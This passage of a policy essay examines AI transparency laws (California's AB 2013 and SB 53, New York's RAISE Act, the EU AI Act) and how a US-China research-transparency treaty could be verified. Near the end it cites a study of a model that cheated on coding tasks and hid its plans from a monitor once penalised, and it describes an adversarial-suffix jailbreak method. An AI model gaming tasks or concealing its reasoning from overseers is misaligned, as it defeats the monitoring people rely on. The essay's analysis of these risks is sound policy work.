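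The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the disclosures help customers compare products, so he applied the intermediate test. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, but he didn't yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. MLex (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on speech, but not a likelihood.

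xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026). The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against the government, supported California. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) that technology companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

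The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

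Even if California wins, the public may learn little about training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the published summaries are quite general, especially OpenAI's. If the attorney general accepts them, xAI will find it very hard to prove that the law exposes secrets. But an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings might learn only which dataset to check, because the law does not clearly require a searchable list of works. Sokhansanj warns that if xAI wins on speech grounds, its arguments would also call into question SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with ordinary financial, environmental and safety disclosures.

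### Confidential access in Europe

The European Union avoids much of this conflict by sending the most sensitive information to officials. The AI Office can examine even source code, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep source code and trade secrets confidential. European law also protects property and the freedom to run a business, but legislators can restrict both if the restriction is proportionate to a public aim. Companies have no free-speech defence as strong as the American one.

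Europe requires large developers to publish training-data summaries that list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they collected from, measured by the amount of content. This is more specific than anything in AB 2013, but the public must rely on the AI Office to interpret the rest. The European approach is therefore a good legal model for limited disclosure but gives little support to total research transparency, which is valuable mainly because outsiders can read the research themselves.

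### How two state laws became narrower

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone well beyond disclosure by requiring the largest developers to have outside audits and a way to shut down their models, and by making their liability for harm clearer. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. Critics had feared that it would discourage innovation and harm developers of open models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, which required transparency instead of imposing regulatory control.

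The bargaining continued after legislators had accepted that compromise. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers. It also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as the technology changed. The committee had approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but by September the bill's author had made further changes "to address opposition concerns". The final law protects a narrower group of employees and leaves any new definition to the legislature.

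The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition, the most important in the bill, and brought it close to California's law.

Companies opposed liability and limits on release more strongly than they opposed the reports, so both states dropped the stricter duties and kept the duty to disclose. Transparency laws are often what remains after a stricter bill fails. Negotiators kept disclosure politically easy by letting companies redact their secrets.

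### What developers support

Some developers have supported mandatory rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, and OpenAI said that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, though his company sued over AB 2013 sixteen months later. A year after the dispute over SB 1047, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply with state law by following federal or European rules instead.

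AI developers were similarly split over Europe's voluntary code of practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, although Google warned that some requirements might expose trade secrets. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts would harm innovation.

AI companies and their investors have also spent money to influence regulation. The backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million, include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards.

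OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during training and testing may be sincere, but it may also suit the company, because a developer that already monitors its agents gains if careless rivals have to pay for monitoring too. Support for mandatory safety rules does not imply support for publishing methods, since the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed would leave their algorithms secret.

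### Federal efforts to override the states

Congress could override all these state laws, with or without passing a national law in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

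A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. He needs Congress, a court, or an agency that Congress has given the power to override it. In November 2026 California was still planning new duties for developers, so the campaign had not yet stopped the states. It may have made them more cautious, because a state that passes an ambitious law now has to expect lawsuits from both the federal government and the industry.

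A president can also impose disclosure duties by executive order, but the next president can revoke them. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An executive order is therefore a weak basis for a policy meant to last for decades.

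On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police" through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still spread good practices, and it gives Congress a list of measures that the companies have already accepted. But it doesn't specify what an auditor may see, or whether the public will be told when an auditor finds a problem.

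### California's autumn proposals

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents changed Newsom's position considerably. His executive order of September 18 asked officials to study onsite evaluators and a "kill switch", a tested way to shut a model down in an emergency. The bill he had vetoed two years earlier would have required a kill switch. The order also brought forward the state's new system for auditors. Officials must publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the registry of auditors by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

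The recommendations Newsom presented on November 18 would go well beyond SB 53. The table draws on CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| Subject | Current California law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company designs its own framework | The state sets a minimum for all large developers |
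| Outside checks | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and release, with unredacted findings sent to regulators |
| Choice of auditor | The company | The state licenses auditors and might assign them |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
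| AI systems that build other AI systems | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Disclosure of the computing power used for this work, and a power to limit it |
| Emergencies | No power to order a shutdown | Immediate shutdown orders, which a company can challenge in court |

An employee of METR told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, because they want the laboratories to keep working with them. Auditors would have less reason to be lenient if the state assigned their work.

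None of this is law yet. Legislators could start introducing bills on December 7, 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Becerra was attorney general when California lost the pregnancy centre case that bears his name, so he has seen a disclosure law fail in court. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the recommendations, particularly those on independent evaluation. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has been elected to Congress and plans to introduce safety legislation there.

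The experts' recommendations would give officials much more information but would leave algorithms secret. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says they would "ensure transparency" about AI that improves itself, but the measures it lists are independent tests, reports and limits on how developers use such systems. Even in California, the American state most willing to regulate AI, and after months of alarming incidents, the experts asked for stronger inspection rather than disclosure of the algorithms.

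### What it would take to pass total research transparency

The AI Futures Project expects opposition from leading companies, especially those whose main advantage is their algorithms. It also expects opposition from much of the executive branch, because governments rarely like to give rivals information that those rivals could use against them. The project is right to expect this, given that xAI has spent a year fighting a law that requires only a summary of training data.

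The policy would also need an agreement with China, since few American politicians would vote to publish their country's methods unless China did the same. The Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all 100 are present. An ordinary law usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, as well as a majority in the House and the president's signature. A president could begin negotiations without Congress, but could not bind later presidents to publish companies' secrets.

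Congress would then have to deal with the property claims. If publishing existing methods reduced the value of each of five companies by $50 billion, the government might owe them $250 billion. It might avoid this by requiring companies to publish only what they discovered after the law took effect, as the Monsanto case suggests, but a company's newest code contains many of its older secrets, so publishing it would expose those too. Giving two or three years' notice would be better. Many methods would leak or lose their value in that time, so the government would owe less compensation. However, companies would also have two or three more years to race.

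Some companies might support forced disclosure. A company with plenty of chips but weaker algorithms would gain more than it lost, and so would universities and companies that build products on other people's models. There are many such beneficiaries, but each would gain only modestly, while the leading developers could lose enormously. In ordinary times the developers would probably lobby harder and win.

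A crisis could change this, but its effect would depend on what went wrong. If a model escaped control and killed people, politicians would probably demand inspections and shutdown powers, as California's experts have already done. If terrorists used a published method, or China stole a model, politicians would probably demand more secrecy. After Hiroshima, the United States briefly chose openness by releasing the Smyth Report. A year later, with legislators still worried about the Canadian spy scandal, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

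Two kinds of crisis would strengthen the case for publication more: proof that a company or government had secretly trained a widely used model to serve its own political ends, or a disaster involving a system that confidential auditors had approved. Either would make people doubt the insiders who were supposed to protect them, and the second would give the government the evidence it needed to argue in court that private inspection had failed. But politicians could instead replace the auditors and give the new ones more power, which would cost much less than publication and face weaker legal objections.

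The AI Futures Project gives Plan A as a whole a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Total research transparency must be less likely than that, because governments could adopt the rest of the plan and rely on filtered reports instead. A serious crisis in the next few years would probably make mandatory audits and faster incident reports much more likely in the United States, but a full ban on research secrecy only slightly more likely.

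## Could rival states be held to openness?

If Congress banned research secrecy, the law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, which could read everything American labs published and keep its own work secret. A government can extend its rules to foreign companies that sell in its market, as the European Union does with the AI Act, but this gives it little control over their research. A company that dislikes the rules can leave the market, or sell an older model there without disclosing the one it uses at home.

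Chinese developers publish a lot by choice. DeepSeek, for example, has released model weights and detailed technical papers, so American researchers learn from Chinese work too. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop as soon as it finds something worth keeping secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

A treaty could turn this choice into a duty, but each government would then have to check that the other was enforcing it. Inspectors would need to know that declared datacenters were doing the work their owners reported, that there were no undeclared ones, that the published research was complete and that nobody was continuing in secret on a smaller scale. A country can prove the first by letting inspectors in. The rest are claims that something doesn't exist, which inspecting declared sites can't prove, though finding one hidden site would be enough to disprove them. *Verification for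 International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an arms control deal needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state to attack. Countries often can't find a level that meets both conditions, so they keep arming even when both sides would be better off with an agreement.

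Suppose that country A promises to publish all its large-scale AI research, and that country B inspects a random share, x, of A's datacenters. If A cheats, it gains 6 when the inspectors miss it and loses 4 when they catch it. Cheating therefore pays on average as long as:

6(1 − x) > 4x

This holds until x reaches 60 per cent, which is the lower threshold, the least inspection that will deter A from cheating.

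But the inspectors also learn how each datacenter gets its power, how the guards work and where the model weights are. B could use this to sabotage the site or steal the model. Suppose that attacking all of A's datacenters would be worth 10 to B, that B can attack only the ones it has inspected, and that B loses 5 by attacking. B gains from attacking when 10x > 5, so the upper threshold, the most inspection A can safely allow, is x = 50 per cent.

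No level of inspection both keeps A from cheating and keeps B from attacking. At 40 per cent inspection A cheats, at 70 per cent B attacks, and at 55 per cent both happen. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Inspection needed to deter cheating | Inspection that is safe for A | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | More than 60% | Up to 50% | No |
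| A loses 9 if inspectors catch it | More than 40% | Up to 50% | Yes, between 40% and 50% |
| Inspectors learn half as much that would help an attack | More than 60% | Any level | Yes, above 60% |
| A can retaliate, so an attack costs B 12 | More than 60% | Any level | Yes, above 60% |
| Successful cheating is worth 16 | More than 80% | Up to 50% | No |

Plan A relies heavily on retaliation. It would put each country's newest datacenters within the other's reach, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this arrangement may be less stable than it sounds. Datacenters, unlike nuclear missiles in submarines, can't survive a first strike, so a government that expects to lose its datacenters has a reason to strike first. It might also strike after a false alarm.

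Total research transparency would partly ease the trade-off, because an inspector would have fewer secrets to steal from a country that had already published its methods. But the weights, the layout of the building and any military work would still be secret, and these matter most to an attacker.

### The inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations set up a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Coe and Vaynman use the commission as one of their main cases. The inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons, while Iraq obstructed them and accused them of spying.

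In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American officials replied that they had helped the inspectors find hidden weapons, and denied that the aim was to overthrow Saddam. In March the *Post* reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system without telling the commission.

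The two purposes were hard to separate even in good faith, because the security services that hid weapons from inspectors also protected Saddam. Anyone who eavesdropped on them to find missiles would also learn how to find him. In December 1998, a few weeks before the first reports, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the units that guarded him. Critics suspected that information from the inspections had helped the two countries choose those targets.

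Iraq had much less to hide than its behaviour suggested. The American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Fear of spying explains only part of the obstruction, because Saddam had other reasons to be evasive, including a wish to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons. But the case shows that a country that has mostly complied can still look guilty because it fears what inspectors will do with their access.

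An AI inspection could raise the same suspicion. Harris and Harris, who think China has already penetrated American laboratories, would presumably see a Chinese auditor as another spy. Friedman argues that Plan A cannot be "trustless", as its supporters call it, because each country must still trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has "managed access" rules meant to limit what inspectors learn. A country facing a challenge inspection (one that another member demands because it suspects a violation) may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their traces, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipe. It can also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If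 it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

The New START treaty similarly let United States and Russian inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. In the example above, such rules raise the upper threshold without lowering the chance of catching a cheat.

Inspectors could treat AI chips in much the same way, by counting them, reading their serial numbers and measuring their power use and network traffic without seeing any code. But it would be harder to tell what the chips were being used for. A banned nerve agent has a chemical signature, whereas an experiment that makes a model more obedient can look just like one that makes it better at AI research. Someone would probably have to read the code to tell them apart, and managed access is supposed to prevent that.

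The convention also allows up to 108 hours between a challenge team's arrival and its entry to the site. A large datacenter would be hard to empty in that time, but a technician could delete the record of an experiment in seconds. AI inspectors would therefore need tamper-resistant logs from before they arrived, which would require keeping monitoring devices on the site all the time.

No country had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025. A country that requests one risks being wrong, or revealing how it knew where to look. A similar right to request inspections under an AI treaty might deter some cheating, but governments could be just as reluctant to use it.

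### What counting chips can establish

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. Some, such as satellite images, need no cooperation from the other country. Others require it to admit inspectors or agree on special rules for chips. A sensible treaty would do as much of the checking as possible from outside AI facilities, because this reveals cheating without giving inspectors an opportunity to spy.

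Large datacenters suit this approach well. Scher (2025) writes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, uses about as much power as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them therefore draws as much power as a fair-sized town, and the owner has often already announced the site. New chips are also easy to track at first because, by Scher's estimate, about three factories in the world make nearly all the main processing parts. Inspectors at the factory gates could record what leaves.

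Finding chips that have already left is harder. *Introducing Plan A* proposes tracing them through the sales records of manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC, but smugglers falsify those records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. That count is based on indictments and press investigations, so it leaves out any undetected smuggling.

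C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 500 chips, so trade records alone reveal very little of the smuggling.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Scher describes three methods, all at an early stage:

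- **Limiting connections.** Groups of chips that train one model must keep exchanging updates to its weights. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes and would take 23 days over a link that carries one megabyte a second. A finished model can send a four-kilobyte answer over the same link in a few thousandths of a second. The limit therefore allows ordinary use but makes training across several groups impractical, unless developers learn to train with much less communication.
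- **Repeating part of the work.** The owner supplies a record of what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a small piece of it elsewhere. If the results match, the record is probably honest. But to rerun the work they need some of the code and data, so they would have to use computers that neither side could copy from.
- **Chips that report on themselves.** The chip records what it has run and signs the record. This would give the most detail, but the country under inspection also owns the chip and can take it apart. Scher doesn't think current chips are secure enough against a determined state.

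How soon these methods will work is disputed. *Introducing Plan A* says the necessary devices would take one or two years to develop. Friedman points out that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspections, accurate reporting and preventing leaks from monitoring equipment as not started or not on track. Both could be right if governments suddenly spent heavily on the problem, but a working prototype would still be far from a device that two hostile governments both trust. Friedman is right to doubt that governments could install such devices almost everywhere within about three years.

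*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic about some agreements. It outlines approaches it considers workable and says that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for security. But it expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. A government can show that a civilian datacenter isn't training a forbidden model much more easily than it can let a rival examine the software in its drones.

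### Ideas and small experiments

Scher's draft treaty would require anyone who owns more than eight H100 equivalents to place them in monitored sites. Eight such chips are worth about $200,000 to $300,000 and, running all year at 40 per cent of their top speed, perform about 10²³ operations. At that rate they would take about a thousand years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws, so nobody could secretly train a current frontier model on them.

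A research team could still test ideas on small models, keep the results to itself, and wait until the treaty collapsed to try the best idea in a large datacenter. Counting chips would not reveal these small tests, or ideas that researchers had not yet tried. Inspectors could, however, compare the published record of large experiments with what the chips had done. A treaty could therefore hold a rival to openness about its large experiments, but not about its ideas.

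This gap grows as AI research makes training more efficient. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once someone can train a dangerous model on hardware like a university's, neither country could rule out a few scattered supercomputers on the other's territory. Ordinary devices are a more distant worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could secretly use that many, although the estimate would be less reassuring if the world produced vastly more consumer devices.

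### The odds for a covert project

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert Chinese project in breach of the deal would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before it. The group gives such a project about a 10 per cent chance of reaching "top-expert-dominating AI" undetected before 2040. An AI of this kind would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The group puts the chance that the deal will have dissolved or become significantly weaker by then at about 50 per cent.

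According to a passage that a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, these figures assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently. On those assumptions, the group is 80 per cent confident that China would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

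In its scenario of a covert project, the group assumes a smaller hoard of about 500,000 chips. The world has about 200 million chips at that point and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the project would have about one chip for every 200 in legal research. The group also assumes that monitoring stops the project from using the best legal models to do its research.

One reader could not see why the project would need more than a decade when, in the same scenario, developers would have reached superintelligence about a year after the pause began. Total research transparency would even give the project most of the algorithms discovered in the meantime. The group answered that most progress comes from computing power, that the project would have far less computing power, and that Plan A would hold back better algorithms.

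The answer depends on how well algorithms are controlled. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by half each year, a project with one-thirtieth of the computing power the leaders once had would match their old position in about five years. If it fell by two-thirds each year, catching up would take about three. The 10 per cent estimate therefore assumes that regulators can greatly slow published research, and that the covert team doesn't make the missing progress itself.

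Another commenter worried about a sudden breakthrough. If a human brain performs about one petaFLOP (a thousand trillion calculations) per second, 1.5 million H100 equivalents have the computing power of more than a million brains. A team that learned to use its chips as efficiently as a brain might not need a giant datacenter. The group replied that such leaps are rare, and that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is a fair reason to consider a breakthrough unlikely in any one year, but it is less reassuring over ten years in which AI could be helping with the research.

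Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025 already exceeds the 500,000 in the group's scenario. Most of these chips are probably in commercial use, and many will have worn out by 2030. But the estimate shows that Chinese buyers could obtain this many chips without a national effort to hide them, so the group's larger figure of 1.5 million doesn't look excessive.

The estimate for the deal itself is the more worrying of the two. A 50 per cent chance of failure over ten years works out at about 7 per cent a year. *Introducing Plan A* cites the record of arms control. START and New START together lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Most of these agreements ended publicly, for political reasons that better monitoring would not have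 removed. A government that feared the same end for Plan A might hesitate to publish its research, because its rival would keep the knowledge after the deal ended.

### A halt needs less disclosure

A treaty that stopped advanced AI research would avoid some of these problems. Scher's draft, based on work with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and create an international agency to watch the chips. Countries could still run existing models, as long as none was already dangerous. Inspectors would mostly need to check that no large training runs were taking place, and neither side would have to share its methods with the other.

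In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a halt raises the upper threshold, because inspectors see less that they could misuse. But it may also raise the lower one, because a small covert project can eventually overtake legal models that have stopped improving, whereas under Plan A those models keep improving and the project stays behind. When a commenter suggested a version of this to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a lot under a halt.

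The commenter had proposed going further and destroying many of the existing chips, the chip factories and their machines. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the treaty failed. The commenter also argued that a covert project would struggle, because AI chips tend to break after about five years and the project could not buy new ones. If it did build a more capable AI, there would be no huge datacenters or robot factories to take over, whereas there would be under Plan A. Kokotajlo wasn't sure, but thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better.

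The commenter was probably right that governments can control chip factories more competently than they can judge thousands of research papers. But neither Scher's halt nor the destruction of chips solves the problem that better algorithms let people do more with the chips they have. Scher would therefore ban AI research as well as large training runs, but he admits that verifying the research ban looks hard and calls it one of the weak points of the plan. Under a halt, governments would have to check that research has stopped instead of checking that published research is complete.

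Both kinds of treaty would be easier to keep if leaders expected a secret superintelligence to destroy its owner too. Scher emphasises that nuclear weapons are different, because they give their owners an advantage. In the example with countries A and B, such a belief would make cheating less valuable, so less inspection would be needed. But a government may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still want an AI slightly more powerful than the treaty allows.

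### What the United States and China have agreed

It's also unclear whether China would want any of these treaties. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan put the American lead in AI at about eight months and noted that China leads in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots and much else. A country in that position may not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

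Friedman argues that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is least likely to accept. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Its leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. Better monitoring wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the two countries would still disagree about who should be ahead.

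The governments have at least begun to talk. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi Jinping agreed there to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. CISS has run unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

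After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November. These steps are much closer to the gradual approach Friedman recommends than to Plan A. He would begin with crisis hotlines, mutual notifications and managed access to declared civilian datacenters, and make the early concessions easy to reverse.

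An incident channel needs no inspectors, so the two governments can use it without solving the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But each government will report only what it chooses to, and it depends on its own companies to tell it what happened.

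## Risks created by the disclosure requirements

A disclosure rule can do harm even when everybody obeys it. If the United States and China published all their research as agreed, this might make the race between their companies closer and give covert projects better algorithms. Attackers could also learn from the published documents, and companies might run fewer safety tests because of the rule. The size of these harms depends largely on who receives the information and how detailed it is.

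### Help for attackers

An attacker gains from a disclosure only if it contains something useful he didn't already have. If a company reports that its model can help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, a terrorist learns which model to try but not how to make anything. The transcript of the test is far more dangerous, because it may contain the model's instructions for making the agent. Similarly, a company can safely announce that two people must approve any copying of its weights, but it shouldn't publish their names.

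Total research transparency would put prompts and the models' written reasoning into a database that outsiders can search on request. Tests for dangerous knowledge would add hazardous information to it unless regulators kept that information out. The proposal allows a small amount of secret information besides weights and data, so regulators could make this exception. But Bostrom points out that most basic AI research isn't tied to a particular application. A better training method, unlike a recipe for a nerve agent, has no separate harmful part that officials could remove.

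In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) published a way to generate strings of odd-looking text that make chatbots answer harmful requests. They developed the strings on models with open weights, but many also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. They warned the companies before publishing, and other researchers have since used the method to test new defences.

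Publication can also push a slow company to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a security flaw made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that AI developers can rely on the software industry's experience with disclosure. They argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosure often favours defenders in software because a company can repair its product and send everyone the update. Society can't update its defences against a new pathogen in the same way. Openness therefore helps most with faults that a developer can fix, such as a weak monitor, and least when a model could give people dangerous information about biology.

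The danger also depends on what a mandate makes public. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, argues that publishing methods is safer than publishing weights. A criminal who has the weights of a finished model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, which takes far less computing power than building a new model from published code. This is a good argument about criminals and small terrorist groups, but a state with large datacenters could build a model from the code.

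Confidential disclosure to officials is safer than publication, but officials can lose secrets too. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit the flaw for spying. Hackers obtained the agency's attack code and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used the code to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

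A sensible rule would require developers to publish a general description of a fault promptly, give the technical details to whoever can fix it, and publish those details after it is fixed. Someone outside the company should also approve any redactions.

### Tests that nobody runs

The AI Futures Project concedes that total research transparency may encourage "safety theater", in which companies do safety work that looks good and avoid work that might look bad. A company could not hide an embarrassing result from anyone, whereas under filtered transparency only auditors and a few other companies would see it.

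Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault. Finding the fault early would save the company $50 million, so the test saves $10 million on average and is worth running. Now suppose the company must publish the result, and a bad one would cost $60 million in lost customers. That adds an expected cost of $12 million, so the company does better by not testing. If only auditors saw the result, and a bad one cost the company $10 million, testing would be worthwhile again.

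Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

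Denmark went further in 2001 by guaranteeing air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment when they reported mistakes. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The increase presumably came from a greater willingness to report rather than from more mistakes. Because Denmark introduced both guarantees at once, it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from confidentiality.

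In medicine, public reporting has had the opposite of its intended effect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with patients elsewhere. Patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but surgeons and hospitals avoided the sickest. Overall, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest.

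A developer could improve its published record in the same way, by choosing tests that its model will probably pass. It could also train the model to produce a cleaner record. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model cheated on programming tasks and wrote down its plans to do so. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

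A company that had to publish all its models' reasoning would be under constant pressure to train them to make that reasoning look respectable. Such training could destroy one of the best sources of evidence that total research transparency is supposed to make available. It may be the most serious form of safety theatre, and regulators would have to forbid it explicitly.

Companies are most likely to avoid tests that could embarrass them when a law makes results public but lets them decide what to test. SB 53 partly has this weakness. If every large developer had to run the same few tests, none could avoid embarrassing results by skipping them.

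Legislators could also treat near misses differently from accidents, as aviation does. NASA's scheme doesn't protect pilots who report accidents or crimes, and public investigators examine serious crashes. Similarly, an AI developer could report a contained escape in confidence, while an attack on another company would lead to a public investigation. But anonymity would protect AI developers less than pilots, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one a report described.

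### Reassurance without information

If companies publish hundreds of pages about safety, people may assume that somebody has read them and found nothing alarming. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure laws usually fail. A document may be too long or difficult to use, and even a short one competes for attention with all the others people receive. Legislators like such laws because they cost the government little. When one fails, they tend to require more disclosures and may never pass the stricter rule that would have solved the problem.

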